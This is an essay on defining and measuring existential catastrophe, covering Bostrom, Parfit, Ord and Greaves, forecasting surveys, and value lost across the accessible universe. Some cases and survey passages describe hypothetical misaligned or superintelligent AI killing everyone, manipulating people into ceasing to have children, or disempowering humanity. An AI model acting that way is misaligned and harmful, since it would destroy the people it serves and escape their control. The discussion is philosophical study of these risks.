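# Measuring existential catastrophe by loss of value across the reachable universe

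## What an existential catastrophe is, and five cases to measure

An existential catastrophe is an event that permanently destroys most of the value the future could have held. Human extinction is the most familiar example, but the permanent collapse of civilisation or its fall into endless tyranny would also qualify. An existential risk is the risk of such an event. Philosophers, many of them at Oxford, have worked on the two ideas since the early 2000s, focusing mostly on nuclear war, engineered pandemics, extreme climate change and advanced artificial intelligence.

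Whether a disaster is an existential catastrophe is a separate question from how bad it would be. We can measure how bad it would be by the number of people it kills, by how much of humanity's future it destroys, or by the value lost across the whole region of the universe that anything from Earth could ever affect, including value that other civilisations might have created there. These measures can give very different results for the same disaster.

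### Two definitions

In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) sorted dangers by how many people they threaten and whether the victims can recover. A danger is "endurable" if people can repair the damage or find ways to cope, and "terminal" if it annihilates its victims or cripples them for good. Existential risks are both global and terminal, meaning the bad outcome would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A world war with conventional weapons would be horrible but not existential, because humanity could eventually recover.

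Eleven years later, Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) revised the definition to a risk that threatens Earth-originating intelligent life with "premature extinction" or the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". Bostrom included "premature" because humanity will end some day whatever anyone does. He counts it as a success if humanity lasts until the universe runs down and has realised a reasonably large part of its potential by then. The word "desirable" makes the definition partly a value judgement, so a rich and technologically advanced future could still be a catastrophe if it contained little of value.

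Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, gives a shorter definition of an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". He says it could take the form of extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, or an unrecoverable dystopia, where civilisation continues in a terrible form. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, treats the two definitions as essentially equivalent. Ord's definition doesn't need to mention extinction separately, since an extinct humanity has no potential left, and he uses "humanity" broadly enough to include new kinds of moral agents that humans might create.

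Loss of potential can be hard to pin down, because a world may lose most of its good prospects but keep a slim chance of regaining them. For this reason, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, proposed defining existential catastrophe by loss of expected value instead.

### Peace, near-extinction and extinction

Much of the case for setting extinction apart from other disasters goes back to *Reasons and Persons*, in which Parfit (1984) compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Each is worse than the one before. He thought most people see the greater difference between peace and the 99% war, but he believed the difference between the two wars is very much greater.

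Parfit's point was about the future. Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation is only a few thousand years old. If that whole possible history lasted a day, everything so far would have taken a fraction of a second. Survivors of the 99% war could still have the rest of that history, but a war that killed everyone would end it. His comparison looks plainly wrong if we count only deaths, because in a world of eight billion people the 99% war kills 7.92 billion and the war that kills everyone adds only 80 million.

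Bostrom later put a rough number on this. A billion people living sustainably on Earth for a billion years comes to at least 10¹⁶ lives of normal length. If each counts as much as a present life, the loss in going from 99% to 100% is over a million times the loss in going from peace to 99%.

Parfit expected two very different groups to agree with him. Classical utilitarians would say, as the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick did, that destroying mankind would be by far the greatest of all conceivable crimes, because it would so vastly reduce the possible sum of happiness. But the argument does not depend on adding up lives. People who see little value in a mere sum of happiness, but care about the sciences, the arts and progress towards a just world, would agree because the highest achievements of those kinds probably lie in future centuries.

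This depends on the survivors recovering. If they were reduced to scattered bands that never rebuilt, most of the future's value would already be lost after the first 99% of deaths, and the last 1% would add little to the loss. Bostrom raised this doubt about nuclear war in 2002, writing that humans in Stone Age conditions may or may not be harder to extinguish than other animals. By 2013 he leaned towards recovery, arguing that anyone who predicts a permanent collapse needs to explain why people would not eventually rebuild.

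### Terms for adding up value

The expected value of an uncertain prospect is the average of its possible values, weighted by their probabilities. A policy with a one-in-ten chance of saving 1,000 lives, and otherwise no effect, has an expected value of 100 lives. The same arithmetic makes very small changes in existential risk look important. Bostrom calculates that reducing the chance of losing 10¹⁶ lives by a millionth of one percentage point, or one in a hundred million, has an expected value of 100 million lives. The 10¹⁶ figure is his most cautious estimate of how many lives the future could hold.

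The probabilities here describe what a reasonable person should believe on the evidence. Before the first atomic bomb test, some people worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know it could not have, but Bostrom still counts the test as the first man-made existential risk because nobody could be certain at the time.

All this arithmetic treats a life that never begins as a loss. It is a loss on the total view, which holds that the goodness of an outcome is the sum of the welfare of everyone who ever lives in it. If a world has ten people, each with a welfare of 8, its total is 80. Adding an eleventh person with a welfare of 5, while leaving the others as they were, raises the total to 85. The larger world is better on this view, even though none of the original ten people is better off.

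Someone who holds a person-affecting view would disagree, because on that view an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone, and the smaller world is not worse for an eleventh person who never exists. In *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, Parfit (2017) imagines that people discover how to live for a thousand years, in a way that leaves them unable to have children. Everyone chooses the long life, and human history ends when they have all died. On a strict person-affecting principle, nothing has gone wrong. Parfit thought the principle deeply mistaken, given what later people could achieve over the next million or billion years. But he granted that it is not obviously mistaken, since one may well doubt that anything can be bad if it is bad for no one.

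His main argument against it concerns conception rather than extinction. A woman, Clare, can conceive a child now who will die of a disease at forty, or wait two months and conceive a different child who will live to eighty. Most people think she ought to wait. But if she does not, her child has no complaint, because that child would otherwise never have existed. Anyone who thinks that conceiving now makes things go worse therefore has to give up the strict principle.

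That still falls short of the total view, because one can believe it is better for happier people to exist in place of less happy people without believing that extra people make the world better. Parfit acknowledged that people disagree about whether extra people do. Some philosophers also hold a weaker position, that bad effects on future generations give us reasons to act, but weaker reasons when no particular person ends up worse off.

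The far future matters even on a strict person-affecting view. Bostrom points out that people whose minds ran on computers, or whose bodies medicine could always repair, might live for as long as their resources lasted. People alive when such technology arrived would then have enormously long futures of their own to lose.

The remaining term, the accessible universe, is the region that something leaving Earth now, at or near the speed of light, could ever reach. It has an edge because the expansion of space is accelerating. The Andromeda galaxy, about 2.5 million light years away, lies well inside. Some galaxies that telescopes can photograph lie outside. We can see them because their light set out long ago, but a probe that left today would never reach them. A billion people living on Earth for a billion years would add up to 10¹⁸ years of life, while Bostrom's lower bound for biological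 humans across the accessible universe is 10³⁴ years.

### Five cases

Case A is a pandemic that kills 99% of people, after which the survivors rebuild. It would be far worse than anything in recent history. Bostrom observes that the Spanish flu and both world wars barely show on a graph of world population over the last century. Case A is still endurable in his sense, and it isn't an existential catastrophe under either definition as long as the rebuilding succeeds. He regards even a delay of several million years as brief when considering the future of the cosmos.

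In case B, a pandemic kills everyone and leaves the rest of the universe untouched. Another intelligent species might later evolve on Earth. Bostrom thinks this is far from certain, and even less likely if the great apes die too. He also sees no guarantee that the new species would have the qualities that make intelligent life valuable, and he still counts every premature extinction of humanity as an existential catastrophe. His phrase "Earth-originating intelligent life" fits awkwardly here, because a species that evolved later would also originate on Earth. Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity* therefore uses "humanity or its descendants" instead. The stars that humanity might have settled remain available to any other civilisation that can reach them.

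In case C, a misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its makers would reject on reflection, kills everyone, then expands through space and makes nothing of value. Bostrom described a smaller version in 2002, in which people give a superintelligent machine a mathematical problem and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. It is essential that the AI in case C makes nothing of value because, as Greaves notes, even an AI with no feelings of its own could replace humanity without an existential catastrophe if it went on to create large numbers of other beings with good lives. If the AI itself counts as intelligence from Earth, then that intelligence has not died out, and case C falls under the other half of the 2013 definition, along with Bostrom's example of a wealthy machine civilisation in which nobody is conscious.

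Case D begins with a takeover in which nobody dies. A permanent dictatorship then confines humanity to Earth, in lives barely worth living. Cotton-Barratt and Ord imagine a similar regime, which uses mass surveillance to prevent rebellion and lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano ruins agriculture and the last humans starve. The eruption is bad, but in their view most of the damage came at the start, when the regime closed off every better future. On the total view, case D has slightly positive value, because the lives are just worth living, but it falls far short of what humanity could have had. That shortfall is hard to account for on a strict person-affecting view. The generation that loses its freedom is worse off, but most people in later generations would not have existed under any other history, so the dictatorship is not worse for them.

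In case E, humanity dies out peacefully after flourishing successors have taken over. These successors may be machines or descendants that have changed beyond recognition. *Homo sapiens* is extinct, as in case B, but this need not be a catastrophe. Bostrom sees no reason to think that the boundaries of a biological species match what we have reason to value, and he adds that permanently ruling out any such transformation might itself be an existential catastrophe. Greaves requires that the successors have the intelligence and capacity for feeling that made humans special, and case E assumes that they do.

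### Three ways to measure them

By the definitions above, B, C and D are existential catastrophes, and A and E are not. The definitions don't determine how bad each case would be. Bostrom says explicitly that his definition doesn't require an existential catastrophe to be bad, all things considered.

There are three ways to measure a catastrophe. The death-count measure is the number or share of living people it kills. The humanity-contribution measure is the loss of value that depends on humanity or its successors continuing. The total-value measure is the net change in all value in the accessible universe, whoever creates or holds it. The table applies these measures on the total view and assumes that humanity's future would otherwise have been good.

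| Case | Living people killed | *Homo sapiens* extinct? | Humanity's contribution lost | Net loss across the accessible universe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: pandemic, survivors rebuild | 99% | No | Little | Little |
| B: pandemic kills everyone | 100% | Yes | All | All of humanity's contribution, minus whatever others make of the empty space |
| C: misaligned AI expands | 100% | Yes | All | All of humanity's contribution, and perhaps some of other civilisations' too |
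| D: permanent dictatorship | None | No | Nearly all | Nearly all of humanity's contribution, minus whatever others make of the empty space |
| E: flourishing successors | None | Yes | Little or none | Little or none |

Cases B and C tie on deaths, extinction and the loss of humanity's own contribution, so they can differ only in the last column. Suppose, with invented numbers, that humanity would have created 100 units of value in space. In case B, other civilisations move into half of the region humanity would have used and create as much value there as humanity would have. That adds 50 units that would not otherwise have existed, so the net loss is 50. In case C, the AI already occupies the region and nobody else can use it, so the loss is the full 100. The loss is greater than 100 if the AI also seizes space that other civilisations would have held even if humanity had survived.

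The gap between B and C depends on the assumptions. If no other civilisation ever comes, B and C both lose 100. If the newcomers in case B filled the empty region with suffering, B would be worse than C.

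## Counting deaths: what the measure captures and what it misses

Cases B and C score the same on the death-count measure. Working this out requires only a population figure and a count of the dead, so it doesn't depend on what other civilisations would do with empty space or whether people who never exist have lost anything. Historians can estimate both figures for past disasters, so a single scale covers an earthquake, a world war and case A. Almost everyone also agrees that billions of deaths would be terrible, whatever they think about the far future.

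Some researchers count deaths because deaths can be quantified, even though they also care about other things. Some philosophers hold that only death and suffering could make extinction bad.

### Where a global catastrophe begins

No agreed threshold separates a disaster from a global catastrophe. *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review of research on extinction risk, describes two proposed thresholds. Bostrom and his co-editor Milan Ćirković counted 10 million deaths, or $10 trillion of economic damage, as enough. The Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish organisation that works on such risks, set the threshold at 10% of the world's population, which is now more than 800 million people. The influenza pandemic of 1918 killed perhaps 3% to 6% of everyone alive, so it meets the first threshold but not the second.

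Forecasters have tended to add a time limit to the 10% threshold. Tamay's *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* describes a set of questions that opened in 2018 on Metaculus, a forecasting website, and defined a catastrophe as a fall of at least 10% in the human population within five years. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* points out that Genghis Khan's conquests and the Black Death each killed about a fifth of the world's people, but over a few decades, so it is unclear whether anything in recorded history would count. Forecasters therefore have few or no past cases from which to estimate how often such catastrophes happen.

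A single threshold also does not distinguish between the outcomes that exceed it. Cases A and B both pass 10%, though one leaves 80 million people to rebuild and the other leaves nobody. Forecasting surveys therefore often add a second threshold for extinction, which is also based on a headcount.

### What the survey numbers mean

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament on threats to humanity, in which experts on particular risks debated "superforecasters", generalists with a record of accurate short-term predictions. The tournament defined catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as fewer than 5,000 people remaining. According to the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median expert gave a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 6% chance of extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and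 1%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion changed either group's forecasts very little.

Neither pair of numbers measures the value of the future. If 4,000 people survived and their descendants rebuilt everything, the forecasters who had predicted extinction would still be right. In case D, a permanent dictatorship with no deaths, a forecaster who had predicted neither catastrophe nor extinction would be right, even though humanity would have lost nearly all its prospects.

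The estimates also depend on the format in which people give them. In a separate survey, members of the public put the chance of extinction about a million times lower when they answered in odds, such as one in a thousand, than when they answered in percentages. One employee of the Forecasting Research Institute guessed that the effect would be weaker among the tournament's participants, who were more used to thinking about probabilities.

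In a 2023 follow-up, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues used a different definition. They asked 22 people, half worried about AI and half sceptical, for the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. They defined this as extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse", in which the world economy stays below $1 trillion a year, or the population below 1 million, for at least a million years. By the end of the study, the worried group's median was 20% and the sceptics' was 0.12%.

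The million-year condition makes this more than a count of deaths. Case A no longer qualifies, because the survivors rebuild. Case D doesn't qualify either, since a dictatorship could keep billions of people at work for ever. A takeover in which an AI seized nearly everything beyond Earth but left a few million people alive with a working economy wouldn't qualify either. The researchers had wanted something closer to Ord's definition but struggled to find a satisfactory test for whether humanity had lost its potential, whereas they could at least say what it would take for a population to stay below a million.

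The two groups gave much closer forecasts for a wider range of harms over the next thousand years, including extinction, a misaligned AI halving the population, and AI pushing human well-being below 4 on a 10-point scale. The worried group's median probability for at least one of these was 40%, and the sceptics' was 30%. Much of this agreement seems to come from the longer horizon, because the same people were far apart on a measure broader than extinction when the deadline was 2100. Their median probabilities that more than 60% of humanity would die within a five-year period before then were 32% and 1%. The worried group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping events in 2045, while the sceptics didn't expect it until 2450. Not all participants would have called that displacement bad, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI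 risk* acknowledges that its definition of an AI takeover may not match people's intuitions about which futures are good.

An earlier survey of AI risk researchers, in May 2021, asked how likely it was that the overall value of the future would be drastically less than it could have been, rather than how many people would die. The questions set no deadline, and an outcome could count even if nobody died. Respondents gave one estimate for a loss caused by too little technical research on AI safety, and another for a loss caused by AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended. About 117 people received the survey and 44 replied, with median estimates of 20% and 30%, respectively. One respondent complained that "drastically less" could describe either a wonderful future that fell short of an even better one or the destruction of the world, and chose a number between what the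 two readings would suggest.

That 30% doesn't show that AI researchers were five times as worried as the tournament experts, whose figure was 6%, because the two groups were asked about different events with different deadlines. Newer surveys are also hard to interpret. In February 2026, 59 people prominent in work on existential risk gave a median of 25% for human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. One of them put extinction alone below 10% and said that disempowerment might not make the future bad. Another didn't consider humans disempowered if their preferences kept a major influence on the future. These respondents may have given similar numbers for quite different events, which is much less likely when the event is defined by a number of deaths.

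### Going extinct and being extinct

The philosophical case for looking only at harm to the living rests on distinguishing the process of going extinct from being extinct, much as we distinguish dying from being dead. Torres (2025) uses this distinction in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* to sort opinions about extinction into three groups. Nearly everyone agrees that going extinct would be bad if it made people suffer or cut their lives short. On an *equivalence view*, nothing else could make extinction bad. On a *further-loss view*, the absence of humanity afterwards is also a loss, and perhaps a far greater one. On a *pro-extinction view*, that absence is an improvement, even if the process of going extinct is terrible.

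Suppose a catastrophe gradually kills more and more people. Most people in all three groups would agree that each death makes it worse, but they disagree about what happens when the last person dies. On an equivalence view, the badness levels off. On a further-loss view, it jumps, which is how Parfit could think the last 1% of deaths mattered more than the first 99%. On a pro-extinction view, things start to improve.

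The simplest argument for an equivalence view is the strict person-affecting argument that nobody is left to be worse off once everyone has gone. The philosopher Jan Narveson used a version of it to argue that we have no duty to keep humanity going. He thought it would not be bad if people freely decided not to have children, even if the species eventually died out as a result.

Elizabeth Finneron-Burns reaches a similar conclusion about right and wrong in *What's wrong with human extinction?* (2017), which Torres quotes. She works from T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, which holds, roughly, that an act is wrong if it breaks a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. To reject a principle, somebody needs an objection to what it would permit, and people who never come to exist have no interests on which to base one. So if a principle allowed extinction without any involuntary harm to the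 interests of people now alive, no one could reasonably reject it, and the extinction would not be wrong.

Torres holds an equivalence view, with some qualifications, but still regards a catastrophe that kills everyone as the worst possible one, because no other could have a higher death toll. People also find it hard to feel the weight of such a large number. One more death seems to matter a great deal when it raises the number of murders from three to four, but not at all when it raises a war's death toll from 1,984,723 to 1,984,724.

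The last people might suffer in ways that the victims of other disasters do not, because they could not take comfort in the world going on. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler argues that knowing extinction was imminent would leave many of us despondent and detached from much of what gives our lives value. An equivalence theorist can include these harms, because they happen to living people. A death count leaves them out, so even on an equivalence view the number of deaths is only a rough guide to how bad an extinction would be.

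We can see the difference in three scenarios Torres imagines, in which a superintelligent AI ends humanity. Torres doubts that this will happen and is interested only in how we should judge it. In the first, the AI attacks with drones and engineered diseases. In the second, it persuades everyone that having children is wrong, and humanity dies out over 120 years. In the third, it kills everyone instantly, without pain or warning.

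The attack and the instant killing have the same death toll, but equivalence theorists may judge them differently. Those who agree with Epicurus that death does not harm the person who dies would find little to regret in the instant killing. Others would call it very bad because they think death can harm someone who feels nothing. The slow fading away involves no deaths, and equivalence theorists would presumably not object to it if the AI used good arguments and people chose freely.

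### What else might be lost

People who hold further-loss views do object. Sidgwick saw nothing obviously wrong with one person's celibacy, but he condemned a universal refusal to have children as strongly as he condemned destroying mankind. Peter Singer, Nick Beckstead and Matthew Wage, whom Torres quotes, write that the worst thing about human extinction would be the absence of future generations, which they consider far worse than billions of painful deaths. The astronomer Carl Sagan calculated in 1983 that about 500 trillion people would be born in the future if the population stayed constant for another 10 million years and each person lived for a century. That is more than 60,000 for every person now alive.

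Comparing those two numbers directly assumes something like the total view, but some further-loss views do not depend on adding up lives. Scheffler connects valuing something with wanting it to last. If humanity disappears, so will singing, dancing, friendship, jokes and acts of kindness, and that is part of what shocks us. The philosopher Hans Jonas argued that humans are the only creatures we know of who can take moral responsibility for what they do, and that morality would therefore vanish with them. Others point to work that would be left unfinished, such as a complete scientific theory of the universe. Günther Anders, who wrote about the atomic bomb, thought extinction would be a second death for everyone who had already died, because no one would be left to remember them.

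An equivalence theorist can accept part of this. If I want music to outlive me, I may be worse off when I learn that it won't, and that is a harm to a living person. Scheffler's argument supports a further loss only if the end of music is still bad once nobody exists to miss it. I doubt either side could prove its case to someone who isn't already inclined to accept it.

These arguments also don't establish how large the loss is. Someone could agree with Scheffler that the end of music and friendship would be dreadful and still see no reason to want 500 trillion people rather than 5 trillion. Some of the arguments also depend on whether other moral agents ever arise in the universe. Ord, for example, suggests that humans may matter because they are the only ones who ever will.

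Pro-extinction views are less common, and most people who hold them don't want anyone to die early. David Benatar, the best-known living defender of the position, argues that existence brings pleasure, which is good, and pain, which is bad, while if nobody exists, the absence of pain is good and the absence of pleasure is not bad. He concludes that non-existence is better, but he accepts extinction only if it happens because people stop having children. The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, whose motto is "May we live long and die out", takes the same position for the sake of other species. A few fringe groups have endorsed killing everyone.

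Even someone who thinks human life is good can doubt that extinction would be bad overall. Greaves notes that some people think humans harm other animals so much that an early extinction would be a net gain, even by total utilitarian standards. Views that give strong priority to reducing suffering may support the same conclusion.

### The five cases, and universal sterilisation

Another case helps separate these positions. Suppose that a contaminant painlessly and permanently sterilises everyone on Earth but doesn't otherwise affect their health. Everyone lives out a natural life, so the contaminant kills nobody, but no other intelligent beings replace humanity after the last people die of old age.

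The table compares the death count with how people would judge each case on an equivalence view and on a further-loss view like Parfit's.

| Case | Living people killed | On an equivalence view | On a further-loss view like Parfit's |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: pandemic, survivors rebuild | 99% | Nearly as bad as B | Far less bad than B |
| B: pandemic kills everyone | 100% | As bad as a catastrophe can be, or close to it | Far worse than its death toll |
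| C: misaligned AI expands | 100% | The same as B, if people die in similar ways | Far worse than its death toll |
| D: permanent dictatorship | None | Bad for the people who suffer under it | Most of what mattered about the future is lost |
| E: flourishing successors | None | Not bad | Little or nothing lost |
| Universal sterilisation | None | Bad, because people did not choose it | Nearly as bad as B |

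Critics of the death-count measure think it makes A and B look too similar. Its defenders can accept this result fairly comfortably, since case A kills almost everyone alive, and they may reasonably ask why we should call that a small part of anything. They can also accept a tie between B and C. If the AI in case C also killed living members of other civilisations, we might count those deaths too, but if it only occupied empty space before anyone else arrived, there would be no more deaths to count.

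A variation on case E is harder for the critics. Suppose that the successors kill all eight billion of us instead of waiting for *Homo sapiens* to die out, and then build a flourishing civilisation. As Torres points out, humanity has not gone extinct by the broad definitions that many writers use, and if the successors' future is as good as ours would have been, there may be no existential catastrophe. Anyone counting deaths would still record the largest mass murder in history. People who agree that we should avoid human extinction may therefore disagree about whether this would count as extinction.

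The death-count measure does worst in Case D, because even people who reject further losses have reason to object to its result. A regime that enslaves everyone and kills no one scores zero, so by this measure it is less bad than a fatal bus crash. Greaves expects that many people who see nothing enormously bad in extinction would still want to count a permanent totalitarian takeover as an existential catastrophe. An equivalence theorist who cares about suffering can at least count the misery of those who live under the regime.

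Sterilisation also scores zero, and it would be easy to miss in a forecast based on headcounts. About 60 million people die in an ordinary year, so with no births at all the population would shrink by only about 4% in the first five years. If the contaminant spread in 2030, the youngest people would be about 70 in 2100, and millions of them would still be alive. A forecast of no extinction by 2100 would therefore be correct, even though extinction had been certain since 2030.

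On an equivalence view, sterilisation is bad, but for a different reason from the one Parfit would give. People who wanted children cannot have them. They grow old with fewer and fewer people to grow food or look after the sick, and they know that humanity will die out. Finneron-Burns's condition also fails, since these are involuntary harms to people now alive.

Suppose, then, that the contaminant also removes the desire for children, that machines look after the old, and that the last generations live contentedly to the end. On an equivalence view, almost the only remaining objection is that nobody consented. Further-loss theorists find this incredible, because they think the lack of consent is a small part of what has gone wrong. A defender of the equivalence view can reply that when we try to imagine these contented people, we keep picturing them as lonely and afraid, so our horror may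 come from suffering that the case excludes.

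## Defining catastrophe by the loss of expected value

A death count misses what people lose in case D, the permanent dictatorship. In her 2023 paper, published in the philosophy journal *The Monist* in 2024, Greaves looks for a definition that captures such losses. She tests a series of candidates against imagined cases.

### From extinction to lost value

Greaves first considers defining existential catastrophe as the extinction of the human species. She then revises this to the premature extinction of intelligent, sentient life that began on Earth, to allow for humanity's successors and for the fact that humanity must end some day. This definition still excludes case D. It also excludes a war that permanently reduces the survivors to subsistence, and a change in climate that permanently cuts the number of people Earth can support but doesn't hasten human extinction. Greaves therefore uses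 premature extinction as a benchmark and counts any event about as bad, or worse, as an existential catastrophe.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord still recommend the term "extinction risk" when someone means only extinction, because everybody understands it. People do confuse extinction with existential catastrophe. Ord has put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at one in six, and the media repeatedly report this as the chance of extinction, as Cremer and Kemp complain in *Democratising Risk* (2024).

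To use extinction as a benchmark, we need to know how much value it would destroy. Greaves defines the value of humanity's future as the value that would be lost if humanity went extinct immediately and painlessly. This excludes anything that would exist regardless, such as the pleasures of aliens we never meet. Because the definition uses the difference in value between two outcomes, we can speak of losing half of it without deciding what an empty universe is worth, just as we can halve the gap between two temperatures without knowing where absolute zero lies.

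The simplest definition of an existential catastrophe would be an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of this value, but that would include some ordinary acts. Suppose I help someone across the road, and the delay changes whom they meet that day, and so which children are later born. If a descendant of one of those children founds a permanent dictatorship a century later, then my help was an existential catastrophe under this definition.

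We could accept that result. It wouldn't give anyone a reason to stop helping people across roads, since refusing to help is just as likely to end in disaster. We could instead require a catastrophe to include the damage it causes, as the 2004 Boxing Day tsunami includes the deaths it caused. But then extinction wouldn't count as a catastrophe either, because most of what makes it so bad is the long absence of people afterwards. We could also count only the losses that someone could have predicted. Greaves thinks that anyone who does this may as well define catastrophe by expected value.

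### A dictatorship with a way out

Let E(now) be the expected value of the future as things stand, E(C) its expected value if event C happened, and E(X) its expected value if humanity went extinct immediately and painlessly. On Greaves's approach, C is an existential catastrophe if

E(now) − E(C) > α × [E(now) − E(X)]

The drop in expected value must exceed a large fraction, α, of the drop that painless extinction would cause. Greaves suggests 90% for α but thinks 50% would also be reasonable.

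Suppose, with invented values, that the future is worth 100 in expectation and extinction is worth 0. At a threshold of 90%, an event has to destroy more than 90. A dictatorship now takes over the world. It has a 99% chance of lasting, which would make the future worth 5, and a 1% chance of falling, which would restore a future worth 100. The expected value becomes

0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × 100 = 5.95

The loss is 94.05, or about 94% of what extinction would have destroyed, so the takeover is an existential catastrophe. Greaves calls this kind of case a dictatorship with a narrow escape hatch. If the regime had more than about a 5% chance of falling, the takeover would no longer count as one at the 90% threshold. At the 50% threshold, it would count until that chance reached about 47%.

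Bostrom's definition requires a permanent loss of potential. Cotton-Barratt and Ord questioned it using the case of a takeover that humanity has a slight chance of escaping. If the definition excludes this takeover, it misses the kind of event we should try to prevent. But if the takeover counts and humanity later escapes, the loss wasn't permanent. Their own definition requires only the loss of a large fraction of expected value.

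They add that losing the last hope of escape later would be a second existential catastrophe. Whether this is right depends on how much of the remaining expected value comes from that hope. In the example above, losing it lowers the expected value from 5.95 to 5, a loss of only 16%. But if life under the regime were worth nothing, the takeover would reduce the expected value from 100 to 1, and losing the last hope would reduce it from 1 to 0. Both events would count, although the first would do 99 times as much damage. An event can therefore qualify by destroying most of the remaining expected value, even if that value is already very small.

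### What "potential" can mean

Bostrom's and Ord's definitions refer to humanity's potential, which is naturally read as the best future still open to it. On this reading, the dictatorship in the example destroys no potential, because the best future is worth 100 both before and after the takeover. Greaves also doubts that any future ever becomes strictly impossible. Even after extinction, there is a tiny chance that a random quantum fluctuation would reassemble humanity atom by atom. We could exclude such possibilities by counting only realistic futures, but "realistic" here means "sufficiently probable", and once we are using probabilities we may as well weight all futures by them.

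Another reading of "potential" is the expected value of the future if humanity followed the best possible policy from now on. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) mentions this as a way to allow for how difficult each future would be to reach. Greaves objects that many catastrophes are so bad because people would not follow the best policy. If everyone under the dictatorship, including the dictators, acted as well as possible, they would dismantle it. She concludes that potential, properly understood, is just expected value, so we may as well use that term.

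A drawback of this definition, which *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* also points out, is that it requires a view about how good the future is likely to be. A pessimist might already think the dictatorship is 95% likely to arrive. Suppose for simplicity that the future would be worth 5.95 in expectation under the dictatorship and 100 otherwise. The pessimist's expected value is then already about 10.7, and the takeover lowers it by only 44%. At the 90% threshold, the takeover is an existential catastrophe by an optimist's estimates but not by the pessimist's. Greaves accepts that an event can fail to qualify because it was nearly certain to happen anyway.

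A similar problem arises with events that have already happened. If everyone has known since 2010 that a permanent dictatorship took over that year, then everyone's expectations in 2023 already include it, and supposing that it happened doesn't lower expected value. Greaves suggests judging the takeover by the evidence people had before it. That seems right for the 2010 case, but it doesn't help with the pessimist, who expected the takeover in advance.

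### A catastrophe and the news of one

Expected value changes only when probabilities change, so the definition has to specify which probabilities to use. Greaves uses evidential probabilities, which are how likely things are given the evidence available to whoever is judging. We have to ask what the future would be worth supposing that the event happens, rather than just track how these probabilities change over time. Tracking them could miss a catastrophe, because nobody is left to become more pessimistic when everyone dies, and a regime that conceals its strength may never alarm anyone.

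One way to suppose that an event happens is to treat it as news, which is called conditioning. We discard every possibility in which the event doesn't happen and scale up the probabilities of the rest. Greaves tests this method with a case called *Secret Lock-in*. A dictatorship takes over, life becomes grim for most people, and a resistance movement forms. People reasonably hope to overthrow the regime within their lifetimes, but advanced AI has made it permanent. At first only the dictators' inner circle knows this, and then everyone else finds out. Intuitively, the catastrophe happened at the takeover, and people only learned about it later.

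Suppose that before the discovery, people think there is a 20% chance that the regime is permanent, leaving a future worth 5, and an 80% chance that they will overthrow it, leaving a future worth 100. The expected value is 81. The discovery makes them 99% sure that the regime is permanent, so conditioning on the discovery lowers the expected value to 5.95. That is a loss of about 93%, which makes the discovery itself an existential catastrophe.

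Greaves prefers counterfactual imaging, which is based on what the event would cause, not what it would reveal. For each way the world might be, we suppose that the discovery happens there and leave everything it doesn't affect as it was. Finding evidence that a regime is permanent doesn't make it permanent, so the probabilities stay at 20% and 80%, the expected value stays at 81, and the discovery is not a catastrophe. This method oddly requires us to imagine that the evidence people find is misleading in most of these worlds.

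Newcomb's problem in decision theory illustrates this distinction. You can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and another that contains a smaller sum. An accurate predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box only if it expects you to take that box alone. Doing so is evidence that the million is there, but doesn't put it there. Conditioning therefore recommends taking only the closed box, while imaging recommends taking both.

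The choice between conditioning and imaging matters less for existential risk than one might expect. When Cotton-Barratt and Ord announced their definition, a reader worried that if bad news is a catastrophe, we should avoid looking into existential risks. But we usually can't make bad news less likely without also making good news less likely, so Greaves doesn't think conditioning would lead people to misuse resources. She prefers imaging because it fits our intuitions better.

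Cotton-Barratt and Ord avoid the problem by using objective probabilities instead. In *Secret Lock-in*, the objective chance of recovery was close to zero before anyone discovered the truth, so the discovery doesn't lower it. But objective probability is harder to define. In the discussion that followed the announcement, one of the two described it as roughly an average of what many hypothetical observers would believe, and a reader replied that an average of subjective opinions is not objective. Greaves considers the chances we use in ordinary descriptions of large-scale events, such as President Kennedy's estimate that the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis was between one in three and even. Such chances could make sense even if physics fixes every event in advance. But biology, psychology and political science might each give different chances for the same event, and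 it is unclear which should count. She finds evidential probabilities simpler, though she thinks one could reasonably choose either.

### Existential hope

An event can also greatly increase the expected value of the future. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call such an event an existential eucatastrophe, borrowing J. R. R. Tolkien's word for the sudden happy turn in a fairy tale. They call the chance of a eucatastrophe existential hope. If the dictatorship in the example falls, the expected value rises from 5.95 back to 100. We can call the takeover a catastrophe and the escape a eucatastrophe without having to say that one cancels the other.

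The origin of life on Earth and the evolution of intelligence may both have been eucatastrophes, if neither was inevitable. Greaves adds the industrial revolution as a possible example, and suggests that settling space or developing friendly advanced AI might be future ones. Cotton-Barratt and Ord believe the idea shows that we should pursue very good outcomes as well as prevent very bad ones.

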